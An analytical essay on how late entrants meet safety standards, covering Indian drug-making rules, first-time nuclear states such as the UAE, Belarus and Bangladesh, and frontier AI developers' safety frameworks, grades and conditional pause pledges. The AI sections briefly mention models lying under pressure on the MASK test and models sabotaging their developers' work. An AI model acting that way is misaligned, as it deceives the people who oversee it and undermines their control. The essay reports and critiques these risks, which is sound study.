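The gap in standards between exports and the home market was public knowledge. In 2014 India's chief drug regulator said that if he applied American standards, he would have to shut almost all of the country's plants, according to ScienceAlert. Many small manufacturers sold only in India, so the FDA's inspections and the WHO's list were irrelevant to them.

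India has since moved its domestic rules closer to the international ones. It revised Schedule M, the part of its drug regulations that covers good manufacturing practice, effective January 2024. The new version requires a formal quality system, risk assessments and better control of suppliers. Large companies had six months to comply and smaller ones had a year, but the government later let the smaller ones apply for an extension up to the end of 2025. The plants most likely to lack proper controls therefore had the most time to comply, and the deaths in Madhya Pradesh occurred during the extension.

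In 2026 the revised rules were due to apply to every manufacturer for the first time. Enforcement depends largely on the states, which license most plants and employ most of the inspectors. State regulators had licensed both the company that made the Gambian syrups and the one that made Coldrif.

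## Suppliers, treaties and a new regulator: countries building their first nuclear plants

No foreign inspector can stop a country from starting its own reactor, whereas American inspectors can turn away pills from a badly run Indian factory. Nuclear safety is a national responsibility, and most of the electricity stays at home, so the country usually has no foreign market to lose. Foreigners still have influence because a country with no nuclear experience can hardly build a plant without their help.

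### Before the first reactor

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear energy, publishes a guide for countries building their first nuclear plants. *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024) divides the work into three phases. In the first, the country studies what nuclear power would involve and decides whether to commit to it. In the second, it passes the necessary laws, sets up a regulator and an owner for the plant, and prepares to sign a contract. In the third, it builds the plant and gets ready to run it. The IAEA expects these phases to take at least 10 to 15 years for a large plant. The whole commitment, including dismantling the plant and disposing of the waste, lasts about a century.

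At the end of each phase, the country checks its progress on 19 issues, including the electrical grid, finance, law, regulation, staff, emergency planning, security and waste. According to an IAEA interview in Nuclear Engineering International, 17 of the 19 are "soft" issues, such as laws, plans and institutions.

Before the plant opens, a new regulator must write the rules, license construction, inspect the work and decide whether the operator is ready, all for the first time. The IAEA therefore suggests getting help from a regulator that has licensed a similar plant. Many latecomers also look for a design that a more experienced country has already licensed.

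All this is advice. A country can invite the IAEA to review its progress, but the IAEA can't stop a country that isn't ready.

### What foreigners can supply

The supplier can provide much more than the reactor. OSW's *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports* (2026) describes how companies in Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, design and build plants, train staff, supply fuel and support operations.

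Under the usual turnkey contract, the supplier also writes most of the safety report that the regulator must assess. The owner still has to defend the report, so it needs people who understand it. There is an obvious danger that the country will adopt safety practices only on paper, because the supplier provides the documents along with the reactor.

The main treaty is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments agreed in 1994 after the Chernobyl disaster. Members must keep their regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. Every three years they report on their own safety, answer written questions from other members and discuss the reports at a meeting in Vienna. The treaty has no penalty for a poor report, so it relies on governments wanting to avoid embarrassment in front of other members.

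The IAEA also sends teams of foreign experts to countries that invite them. Some teams compare the regulator's work with IAEA standards, and others examine how a plant operates. Plant operators run similar reviews through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded in 1989, also in response to Chernobyl. Its teams of staff from other plants watch the daily work and report to the plant's managers. WANO also reviews new plants before they start up. It keeps its reports confidential, which helps staff speak frankly but prevents the public from checking whether managers acted on the findings.

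None of this gives a country an independent regulator. A government can hire an excellent inspector, but it must let that inspector delay a project on which it has staked billions of dollars. It can hire experienced operators for a few years while its own staff gain experience on shift. Whether its own staff report mistakes depends largely on how their managers treat the first person to report one.

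### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) published its nuclear policy in April 2008. That year William Travers, a former executive director for operations at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, began setting up its nuclear regulator, according to MEED's *William Travers* (2013). China had taken advice from foreign aviation regulators, but the UAE put a foreign regulator in charge. The nuclear law of September 2009 formally created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) and placed Travers under an all-Emirati board.

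The UAE also needed an agreement with the United States, because the Korean reactor it would choose contained American technology. American law allows major nuclear exports only to countries with a formal cooperation agreement. In its agreement, which took effect in December 2009, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, either of which can produce material for a bomb. This was a strict condition for buying the technology, but it concerned weapons, so a country could meet it and still run its reactors badly.

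Later that month the UAE chose a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four reactors at Barakah, on the coast of Abu Dhabi. This choice made it easier for the UAE to copy foreign rules. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) explains that Korean and American nuclear regulations are similar, and that FANR drew heavily on American and IAEA guidance. FANR also signed cooperation agreements with South Korea's nuclear safety institute and the American regulator in 2010.

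The IAEA team, 13 senior experts from 12 countries, visited in December 2011, while FANR was still considering the application to build. They were satisfied with the regulator's progress but wanted a national policy on radioactive waste, clearer roles for the emergency services and targets for training Emiratis to take over from foreigners. The UAE was already educating 166 students, who had to work in the industry for five years afterwards. They could choose the regulator or the plant's owner, which offered comparable terms, so the owner couldn't simply outbid the regulator for the best graduates.

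Construction of the first unit began in July 2012. The owner, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), applied for an operating licence in March 2015 and expected to open the unit in 2017. ENEC then postponed the opening to 2018, partly to give staff more time to become proficient, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In March 2018 South Korea's president and Abu Dhabi's crown prince celebrated the end of construction. Two months later the operator, Nawah, a joint venture of ENEC and KEPCO, announced that it would not load fuel until late 2019 or early 2020. It needed the time to finish training operators and get regulatory approval, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 start-up schedule revised for operator training*.

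The operator announced the delay, but it could not have gone ahead without a licence from FANR. FANR first had to certify the people who would run the reactor, a key requirement for the licence, according to World Nuclear News' *First Barakah operators receive regulatory certification*. In 2018, an IAEA team also advised the operator to finish its preparations. FANR granted the licence in February 2020, and the unit first supplied the grid that August, 29 months after the celebration.

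Leaving a finished reactor idle for so long suggests that the UAE wanted more than to look safe. The delay was expensive, since one Barakah unit generates about a sixteenth of the country's electricity. The UAE could wait because it had plenty of money and natural gas, but a poor country with regular power cuts would have found waiting much harder.

### Barakah's record

All four units have been in commercial operation since September 2024. They generate about 40 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of the country's electricity, according to *United Arab Emirates* by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. That is roughly 85% of the 47 terawatt-hours or so they would generate if they ran at full power all year. The world average in 2025 was 83.7% (World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025*). Frequent breakdowns would lower a plant's figure, but a high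 figure doesn't prove that a plant is safe, because putting off maintenance can also increase output.

Barakah's most serious test so far came in May 2026, when a drone hit an electrical generator outside the plant's inner perimeter and unit 3 lost grid power. Losing grid power is dangerous because a reactor's fuel stays hot after shutdown and the cooling pumps need electricity. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011 after a tsunami disabled the backup generators. Barakah's emergency diesel generators worked, and radiation levels stayed normal.

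IAEA experts who visited in October judged the response effective, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026). They praised the quick restoration of grid power but recommended better emergency arrangements and closer coordination between the organisations involved. In 2011, earlier IAEA experts had made a similar point about emergency roles.

Barakah still depends on South Korea. KEPCO's nuclear subsidiary, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), agreed to supply 400 qualified staff until 2030 under an $880 million contract (World Nuclear News, *Completed Barakah 1 awaits permission to load fuel*). In December 2026 another Korean company, which had made the first twelve cycles of fuel, confirmed that it would supply six more (World Nuclear News, *Korea to supply more nuclear fuel for Barakah*, 2026).

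The regulator has become more Emirati. When Christer Viktorsson, a Swedish-Finnish physicist, took over from Travers in 2015, about 57% of its 186 staff were Emirati. He told The National at the time that the country could not rely completely on expatriates. By February 2026, 78% of its nuclear inspectors were Emirati (Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026)). In June an Emirati, Hamad Al Kaabi, replaced Viktorsson (Madhyamam's *UAE appoints Hamed Al Kaabi as nuclear regulator chief*).

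More Emirati staff will help the regulator last, but they won't make it independent. The country's president appoints the regulator's head and also rules Abu Dhabi, whose state company owns the plant. The long wait for unit 1 is a good sign that safety can prevail under this arrangement. Ordering the plant to shut down would be a harder test, because it supplies a quarter of the country's electricity.

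### Belarus and Bangladesh

Belarus bought two Russian reactors for a site near Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania. In July 2016 workers dropped the first reactor's pressure vessel, the 330-tonne steel container that holds the fuel, during a practice lift. An opposition politician made this public roughly two weeks later, and the energy ministry confirmed an incident only after that. Rosatom said the vessel was undamaged but agreed to replace it when Belarus insisted.

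The replacement suggests that Belarus was a demanding customer, since it could have accepted Rosatom's assurance and saved time. Its silence is more worrying, because if officials announce an accident only after someone else has, there may be others that nobody has announced.

Belarus had also volunteered for the "stress test" that the European Union introduced after Fukushima, a review of how well a plant would withstand earthquakes, floods and loss of power. In 2018 European regulators published findings that were positive overall, but they recommended improvements. Belarus adopted a plan in 2019 to carry these out. The first unit began supplying electricity in November 2020, before the European regulators had checked the improvements. They visited in early 2021 and reported progress on the seven recommendations they considered most urgent, though some of the work was unfinished. In December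 2021 another foreign team returned to examine Belarus's own regulator, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Report to Belarus*.

Belarus's Ostrovets plant is a rare case in which a neighbour could close its market to a new plant's electricity. Lithuania had passed a law against buying power from Ostrovets, and it stopped trading power with Belarus when the first unit started. Because Lithuania opposed the plant altogether, Belarus had little reason to think that any particular safety improvement would reopen the market. The ban therefore probably worked more as a punishment than as a safety condition for market access.

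Bangladesh also bought two Russian reactors, for Rooppur, and construction began in November 2017. Five years later, IAEA reviewers were still advising it to establish a national safety policy, revise its basic nuclear safety rules and make sure the regulator had enough qualified staff. The equivalent IAEA team had visited the UAE seven months before construction began there, when mistakes were much easier to correct.

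In August 2025 a second team spent two and a half weeks at the plant. It found the staff knowledgeable and professional but recommended improving fire safety, supervision of operations and protection of equipment during testing (IAEA, 2025). The regulator granted an operating licence in April 2026. A follow-up mission typically comes within two years, so a plant can start up before foreign experts have checked whether it took their advice. The IAEA says these missions are neither regulatory inspections nor exhaustive assessments of a plant's safety. Only Bangladesh's own regulator, which had lacked a proper staffing plan, could insist on the improvements.

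The first Rooppur unit supplied its first electricity on 17 November 2026, at 350 of its 1,200 megawatts. It is due to undergo about ten months of trial operation (World Nuclear News, *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy*, 2026).

| Plant | Supplier | Construction began | First electricity | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah, UAE | South Korea | July 2012 | August 2020 | Four units in commercial operation, the last since September 2024 |
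| Ostrovets, Belarus | Russia | November 2013 | November 2020 | Two units in commercial operation, the second since November 2023 |
| Rooppur, Bangladesh | Russia | November 2017 | November 2026 | First unit in trial operation |

### South Korea's forged certificates

South Korea was once in the same position as these countries. It bought its first reactor from the American company Westinghouse and opened it in 1978. It then learned to design its own, and three decades after opening the first it sold four to the UAE. Few latecomers in any industry have done better, but South Korea's nuclear industry was faking safety documents while the country built its reputation as an exporter.

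Each important part in a nuclear plant needs a certificate showing that it has passed its tests. In November 2012 South Korea's government disclosed that eight suppliers had forged about 60 certificates over a decade. The forged certificates covered more than 7,000 parts, such as fuses and cooling fans, most of them in two reactors at Yonggwang. KHNP, the plant's operator, shut both reactors while it replaced the parts.

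A second, worse discovery came in 2013, when an anonymous tip led the regulator to control cables with false test results in four newer reactors. These cables carry commands to safety systems during an accident, and some had failed tests that simulated one. The regulator ordered two of the reactors to shut down and kept the other two from running. Cables at Shin Kori 3, the model for the Barakah reactors, also failed when engineers retested them, and replacing them delayed that reactor. By October 2013 prosecutors had indicted 100 people, including a former head of KHNP.

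The fraud lasted because buyers checked the certificates but rarely repeated the tests, so they accepted forged certificates as readily as real ones. Like Ranbaxy, the companies had learned which documents a careful manufacturer would have.

KHNP's own managers had also hidden a power failure from the regulator for a month. In February 2012 the country's oldest reactor, Kori 1, lost all power for 12 minutes during maintenance when a backup generator failed to start. The managers concealed their mistake despite having decades of experience, foreign training and membership of WANO.

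South Korea uncovered the frauds, closed reactors at great cost and prosecuted those responsible, which a weaker regulator might not have done. But for the UAE, the scandal was a warning about relying on a supplier's documents and about learning to run a plant from a company with such recent problems.

### Too few reactors to compare

Researchers don't seem to have compared the accident or incident rates of early and late nuclear countries. Severe accidents are too rare for such a comparison to reveal much. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and five reactors have had a major meltdown: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years.

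The reactors at Barakah and Ostrovets had run for only about 28 reactor-years by December 2026. At the historical rate, we would expect 0.007 meltdowns in that time. Even if these reactors were ten times as dangerous as the average, they would have had a 93% chance of running that long without a meltdown. Their clean record is therefore almost no evidence that they are as safe as older plants.

The major meltdowns happened in the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, all of which had years of nuclear experience. But experienced countries have run most of the world's reactors, so most accidents would have happened there even if latecomers were somewhat more dangerous.

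Lesser incidents are more common, but the numbers depend on what operators report, as they do with airlines. Kori 1 would have had a better record if its managers had succeeded in hiding the power failure. Latecomers' reactors are also newer designs with better safety equipment, which makes it hard to tell how well they are run.

### One accident hurts every operator

Nuclear operators have an unusually strong reason to care about each other's safety, because an operator that follows every rule can still lose its plant after a mistake on another continent. After Fukushima, Germany quickly closed eight reactors that had not had an accident. Russia's reactor industry saw little activity for two decades after Chernobyl, according to Thomas (2018).

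If this motive matters, experienced operators should help latecomers even when a competitor made the sale. There is some evidence that they do. WANO's members include operators of American, French, Russian and Korean reactors. The 14 experts who examined the Russian-built Rooppur plant for the IAEA in 2025 came from eight countries, including France, Britain and the United States. Russia sent only an observer. Reputation can't be the whole explanation, since one of the eight countries was Germany, which had closed its last reactors in 2023. Radiation also crosses borders, so even countries without reactors want their neighbours to run theirs well.

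We would also expect more help after an accident, when operators are most worried, and they created WANO in response to Chernobyl. We would expect help to focus more on preventing disasters that would make the news worldwide than on problems that stay local. The UAE's reactors had plenty of foreign help, but IAEA reviewers found the country's arrangements for radioactive waste incomplete in 2011 and again in 2018. This fits the expectation but is weak evidence for it, because countries with much longer nuclear experience have also been slow to deal with their waste.

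But a shared reputation also gives operators a reason to correct a latecomer's faults without publicizing them, because bad publicity about one plant harms all the others. Suppliers have an even stronger reason to keep faults quiet, because they want to sell more reactors. RUSI's *In Nuclear Organisations, Russia Continues to Wield Outsized Influence* describes an international group whose reviews of Russian reactor designs help countries decide whether to license them. Russia chaired the group, and every other member was either a Rosatom customer or seriously interested in becoming one.

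## How the leading AI developers set the standard, and how late entrants compare with it

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote most of the safety standard for AI developers, starting in 2023, and they are still changing it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) alone went through five versions between February and July. A new AI developer therefore has much less to follow than a country building its first nuclear plant, which can use IAEA guidance that draws on decades of experience elsewhere.

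### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic's safety framework of September 2023 put into practice an idea that METR had introduced that year. METR first compared frameworks in August 2024, when only three were available. By December 2025 there were twelve, and METR's page still gave that number in November 2026.

Eight of the twenty companies that made the Seoul promise had not kept it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The other two were IBM, which only summarised how it already governed AI, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on the user's device.

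Among the twelve developers at or near the frontier, the three incumbents had published a safety framework by December 2025, and so had the American latecomers, Meta, xAI and Amazon. Mistral, the French latecomer, and the five Chinese ones had not. When they entered can't explain this split, since xAI and Mistral both started in 2023 and made the Seoul promise.

### How much a latecomer could copy

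Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on behalf of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria drawn from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could earn up to 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored highest, followed by G42 of Abu Dhabi (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

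Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. They call this the peer ceiling.

| Part of the framework | Median | Highest company | Copying every best provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
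| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

A latecomer could therefore write a framework much stronger than any incumbent's using only what was already public. Anthropic could also have gained 20 points by copying from the others, so a lack of examples does not explain why most frameworks are weak.

The gap is widest in governance, which includes who can stop a release and who checks that staff follow the rules. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors. Yet eight of the twelve AI companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. In risk analysis, by contrast, even a company that copied the best practices of all the others would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good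 methods for setting limits on AI risk may not exist yet, which would leave latecomers with none to copy.

No company had earned the remaining 46 points of the overall score. For example, all twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Some of the best provisions came from companies that weren't incumbents. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. G42 was the only company with a management committee dedicated to AI risk, and Nvidia promised regular safety drills. SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, which may partly explain why G42 did well on SaferAI's criteria.

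The 54% figure measures only how easily a company could copy the words. A lawyer could write a promise of yearly outside audits in an afternoon, but the audits would take money and staff time every year. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies outside the frontier may publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. A high score could therefore mean that a company has adopted safety practices only on paper.

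### Nine developers graded

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute tried to look beyond companies' written promises. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling far more capable AI ("existential safety"), governance, and information sharing. The evidence included public documents, the companies' survey answers, and outside safety tests of their models.

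Seven experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best. They graded against absolute standards, so every company could have done well. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas, using a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Developer | Start date | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey |
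|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 2013 or 2025 | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba | 1999 or 2023 | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

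The incumbents' average grade was 2.32, and the latecomers' was 0.75. The latecomers were not catching up. Of the five the institute had graded before, only Meta improved, while Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower grades. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Some of this movement may come from changes in the index itself. The institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and one of the seven experts was new. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not this one, so the graders had less information about it.

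The gap between latecomers and incumbents also varies with the kind of evidence. In risk assessment, which depends heavily on what a company publishes about its own tests, the incumbents each got a C+ while Z.ai and Alibaba got an F. For current harms, where outsiders' tests of the models count for much more, Z.ai and Alibaba got a C-, just below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received. Outsiders with access to a model can test it whatever its developer publishes, so these two companies' models may be closer to the incumbents' in safety than their overall scores suggest. This doesn't apply to DeepSeek and Mistral, whose models also did much worse in the outside tests.

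The scores still depend heavily on disclosure. The institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely say. The type of customer a company serves may also affect its scores, since firms selling to other businesses were the most open in Stanford's transparency index of December 2025.

Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Stricter graders would lower every company's marks, but they might be hardest on companies that dismiss such risks. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The complaint has some merit, because one indicator is whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards, which is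 very hard to do once they have the weights. But Z.ai also releases weights and scored more than twice as high as Mistral, and a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework.

A latecomer that matched the incumbents would still not score well with the graders. No company had run trials of how much its flagship model would help people cause serious harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. The highest grade for existential safety was a D+.

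### Age and score

The three companies that failed all started in 2023, one each in the United States, China and Europe, under very different laws. This is the index's best evidence that lateness itself matters, because no one country's conditions can explain all three failures. But Anthropic has the highest score, three times that of Z.ai, which is two years older.

A rank correlation between company age and score summarises the pattern across all nine companies. It is 1 if older companies always score higher, 0 if age and score are unrelated, and −1 if younger companies always score higher. The result depends on whether Meta's age is counted from its first research lab or its present frontier lab, and Alibaba's from its founding or its first Qwen models.

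| Date for Meta | Date for Alibaba | Rank correlation of age and score |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2023 | 0.73 |
| 2025 | 2023 | 0.56 |
| 2013 | 1999 | 0.51 |
| 2025 | 1999 | 0.37 |

With nine companies, chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.7 or stronger, positive or negative, roughly one time in twenty. Only the first combination of dates reaches that level, and barely. It is also inconsistent, because it dates Meta from its first AI research and Alibaba from its first Qwen models. Alibaba's founding date is even less useful, since the company was an online marketplace in 1999. Dating both companies from their current frontier efforts gives 0.56, the most sensible figure. This suggests that older developers do better, but the correlation could easily be a coincidence.

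Among the six latecomers, the relationship between age and score depends entirely on the start date used for Meta, the highest scorer. Meta is the oldest of the six if it dates from 2013 and the youngest if it dates from 2025.

Incumbents average 2.32 on safety practices and latecomers 0.75, but the comparison is partly circular. Anthropic counts as an incumbent because of its safety practices, so it was likely to score well on them. If we classify it by its founding date instead, the incumbents' average falls to 2.15 and the latecomers' rises to 1.03. The gap is still large, but the incumbents' average then covers only two developers.

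Whether a company answered the survey predicts its ranking better than its age does. The five companies that answered all ranked above the four that didn't. Missing answers may have lowered some grades, but a company with good practices also has more reason to answer, and the index can't separate these explanations. Nine companies are also too few to separate the effects of age, country, size and open weights. The ranking does show that a fairly young company can lead, and that companies don't always copy the leaders even when they have had years to do so.

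### Pledges to pause

Latecomers are failing to meet a standard that has itself weakened in one important respect. The graders found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

Anthropic's change was the most explicit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the framework as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did, although Stelling and colleagues note that this version also let Anthropic consider lowering its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it writes that it "cannot commit to following"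 the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

The current version, from July, still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or those that coincide with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research.

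- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches their precautions.
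- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* stated in April 2025 that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would still keep its own safeguards more protective. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that this framework remained the foundation of its approach.

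Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes comparison with other public models part of the ordinary decision to release a model. When a model could help people cause severe harm, the company considers the capabilities and safeguards of those other models. If they are just as capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company can also judge its protection of model weights adequate if that protection matches what others provide for similar models.

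In its 2025 framework, which METR quotes, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, so Meta's model would not reach it if another company's model already made the attack possible.

### How a careless latecomer loosens the rules

Suppose a latecomer releases a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, with safeguards that are easy to remove. If Google DeepMind has a model with the same ability, it can count the latecomer's model as a reason why its own adds little risk, and so accept weaker safeguards than before. OpenAI may lower its requirements if its four conditions hold. Under its 2025 rule, Meta could conclude that its model is no longer the only one that makes the attack possible.

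Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against this kind of misuse whatever its competitors do. Its two promises to delay, however, depend on those competitors. The first applies only while Anthropic has a clear lead, so a close follower would end it. The second applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model has a good case for its safety, so a single exception would end it. Anthropic could then argue that its own model adds little to the risk that others already pose, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve any decision that relied mainly on this argument.

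Judging a developer only by the risk it adds can be misleading. Suppose, using invented figures, that one weakly protected model raises the yearly chance of a major attack from 1% to 5%. A second model with the same capabilities and safeguards might raise it only to 5.5%, because most would-be attackers already have the help they need. The second developer can truthfully say it added only half a percentage point. But if the first developer then repairs its safeguards, the chance stays at about 5%, because attackers switch to the second model. Neither company can now reduce the risk much alone, and each can say that its own share is small. If the first model was open-weight, its developer can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

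A latecomer has this effect only if its model is about as capable as the incumbent's. The best open-weight models trail by a few months, so an incumbent's newest model should usually have to meet the full requirement at release. The clauses matter more later, when latecomers have caught up with that model and the incumbent reconsiders its safeguards. This resembles the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, and Anthropic's policy in effect incorporates that result.

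There is no clear evidence that a latecomer has led an incumbent to loosen its safeguards in this way. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen. The clauses also apply to any competitor, so the incumbents may have written them with each other in mind. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment it makes under its clause.

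### The developers' reasons

Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Google DeepMind similarly writes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body cited by Stelling and colleagues, adds that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

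These reasons are strongest when the danger comes from users. An attacker will choose the least protected model, so one company's strict filters achieve little if an equally good model has none. The reasons are weaker when the danger comes from the model itself, such as one that sabotages its developer's work. A company that prevents this in its own model reduces the risk whether or not others do the same. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. For models that could speed up AI research, its test of deployment safeguards doesn't include what other companies' models can do, although its test of security still does.

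The graders were not persuaded, and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute warned that conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on Anthropic's first framework and the similar ones that followed. Companies that copied Anthropic's original promises may now make their own conditional too.

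Some changes have strengthened the standard. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework added lower warning levels for some risks, so that precautions begin before a model reaches the most dangerous level. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises that outsiders who review these reports may publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential details. In 2025 none of the twelve companies had promised evaluators that freedom. A latecomer copying Anthropic's framework today would therefore get a better rule on outside criticism than a year earlier, but a weaker rule on when to stop.

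## xAI, Meta and the newer American labs

Between winter 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose in the Future of Life Institute's ranking and xAI fell below Meta. Yet xAI was publishing far more about safety by July 2026 than it had a year earlier. It had previously released a leading model without a system card, and it now published one with nearly every model. However, its safety framework had become harder for outsiders to check.

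### xAI's first framework

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. The company promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but its *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 10 February, left the thresholds blank. For the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, the draft listed the threshold as "X%" and gave 15% as an example. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test, and the best language models had already reached 35.4%.

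In July xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that the company claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. People had been using Grok 4 for about six weeks before xAI published its test results in a card on 20 August. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported that the model's biology skills significantly exceeded those of human experts.

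The final framework from xAI (2025) has the same date. It still listed the virology test but set no threshold for it. Instead, it set two other limits that a model should meet for release:

- The model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- The model should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares its answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

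The biology limit is based on how well the safeguards work, not how much the model knows. It stays the same however capable Grok becomes, whereas most frameworks require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. A persistent user could also get an answer even if the safeguards meet the limit. If safeguards let through 4% of attempts at random, someone who tried 20 versions of a question would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. Real safeguards don't fail at random, so the true chance could be much lower or higher.

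The honesty limit is easier to criticise. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, published by AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that the MASK test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. A model could tell the truth throughout the test and still sabotage its developer's work. A model could also fail because it readily plays any role a user gives it, which is a much smaller problem.

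### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI exceeded its own honesty limit within a week. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, gives the coding model a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company released it anyway, explaining that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But the same card notes that people could use it as a general chat model, and the framework had no exception for coding models.

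xAI published the score without mentioning that it was over the limit. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) reported the violation a month later, after AI Lab Watch had pointed it out. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of trying to break its policy "quietly".

The Future of Life Institute calls xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because it found no procedure that links a breach to a decision about release. The framework's emergency measures were also optional. Under them, xAI "may" revoke accounts or shut the system down if Grok is contributing to a catastrophe.

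If MASK is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, the release probably did little harm. But xAI clearly adopted a safety practice without following it. Outsiders can rarely prove this, but here they could because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

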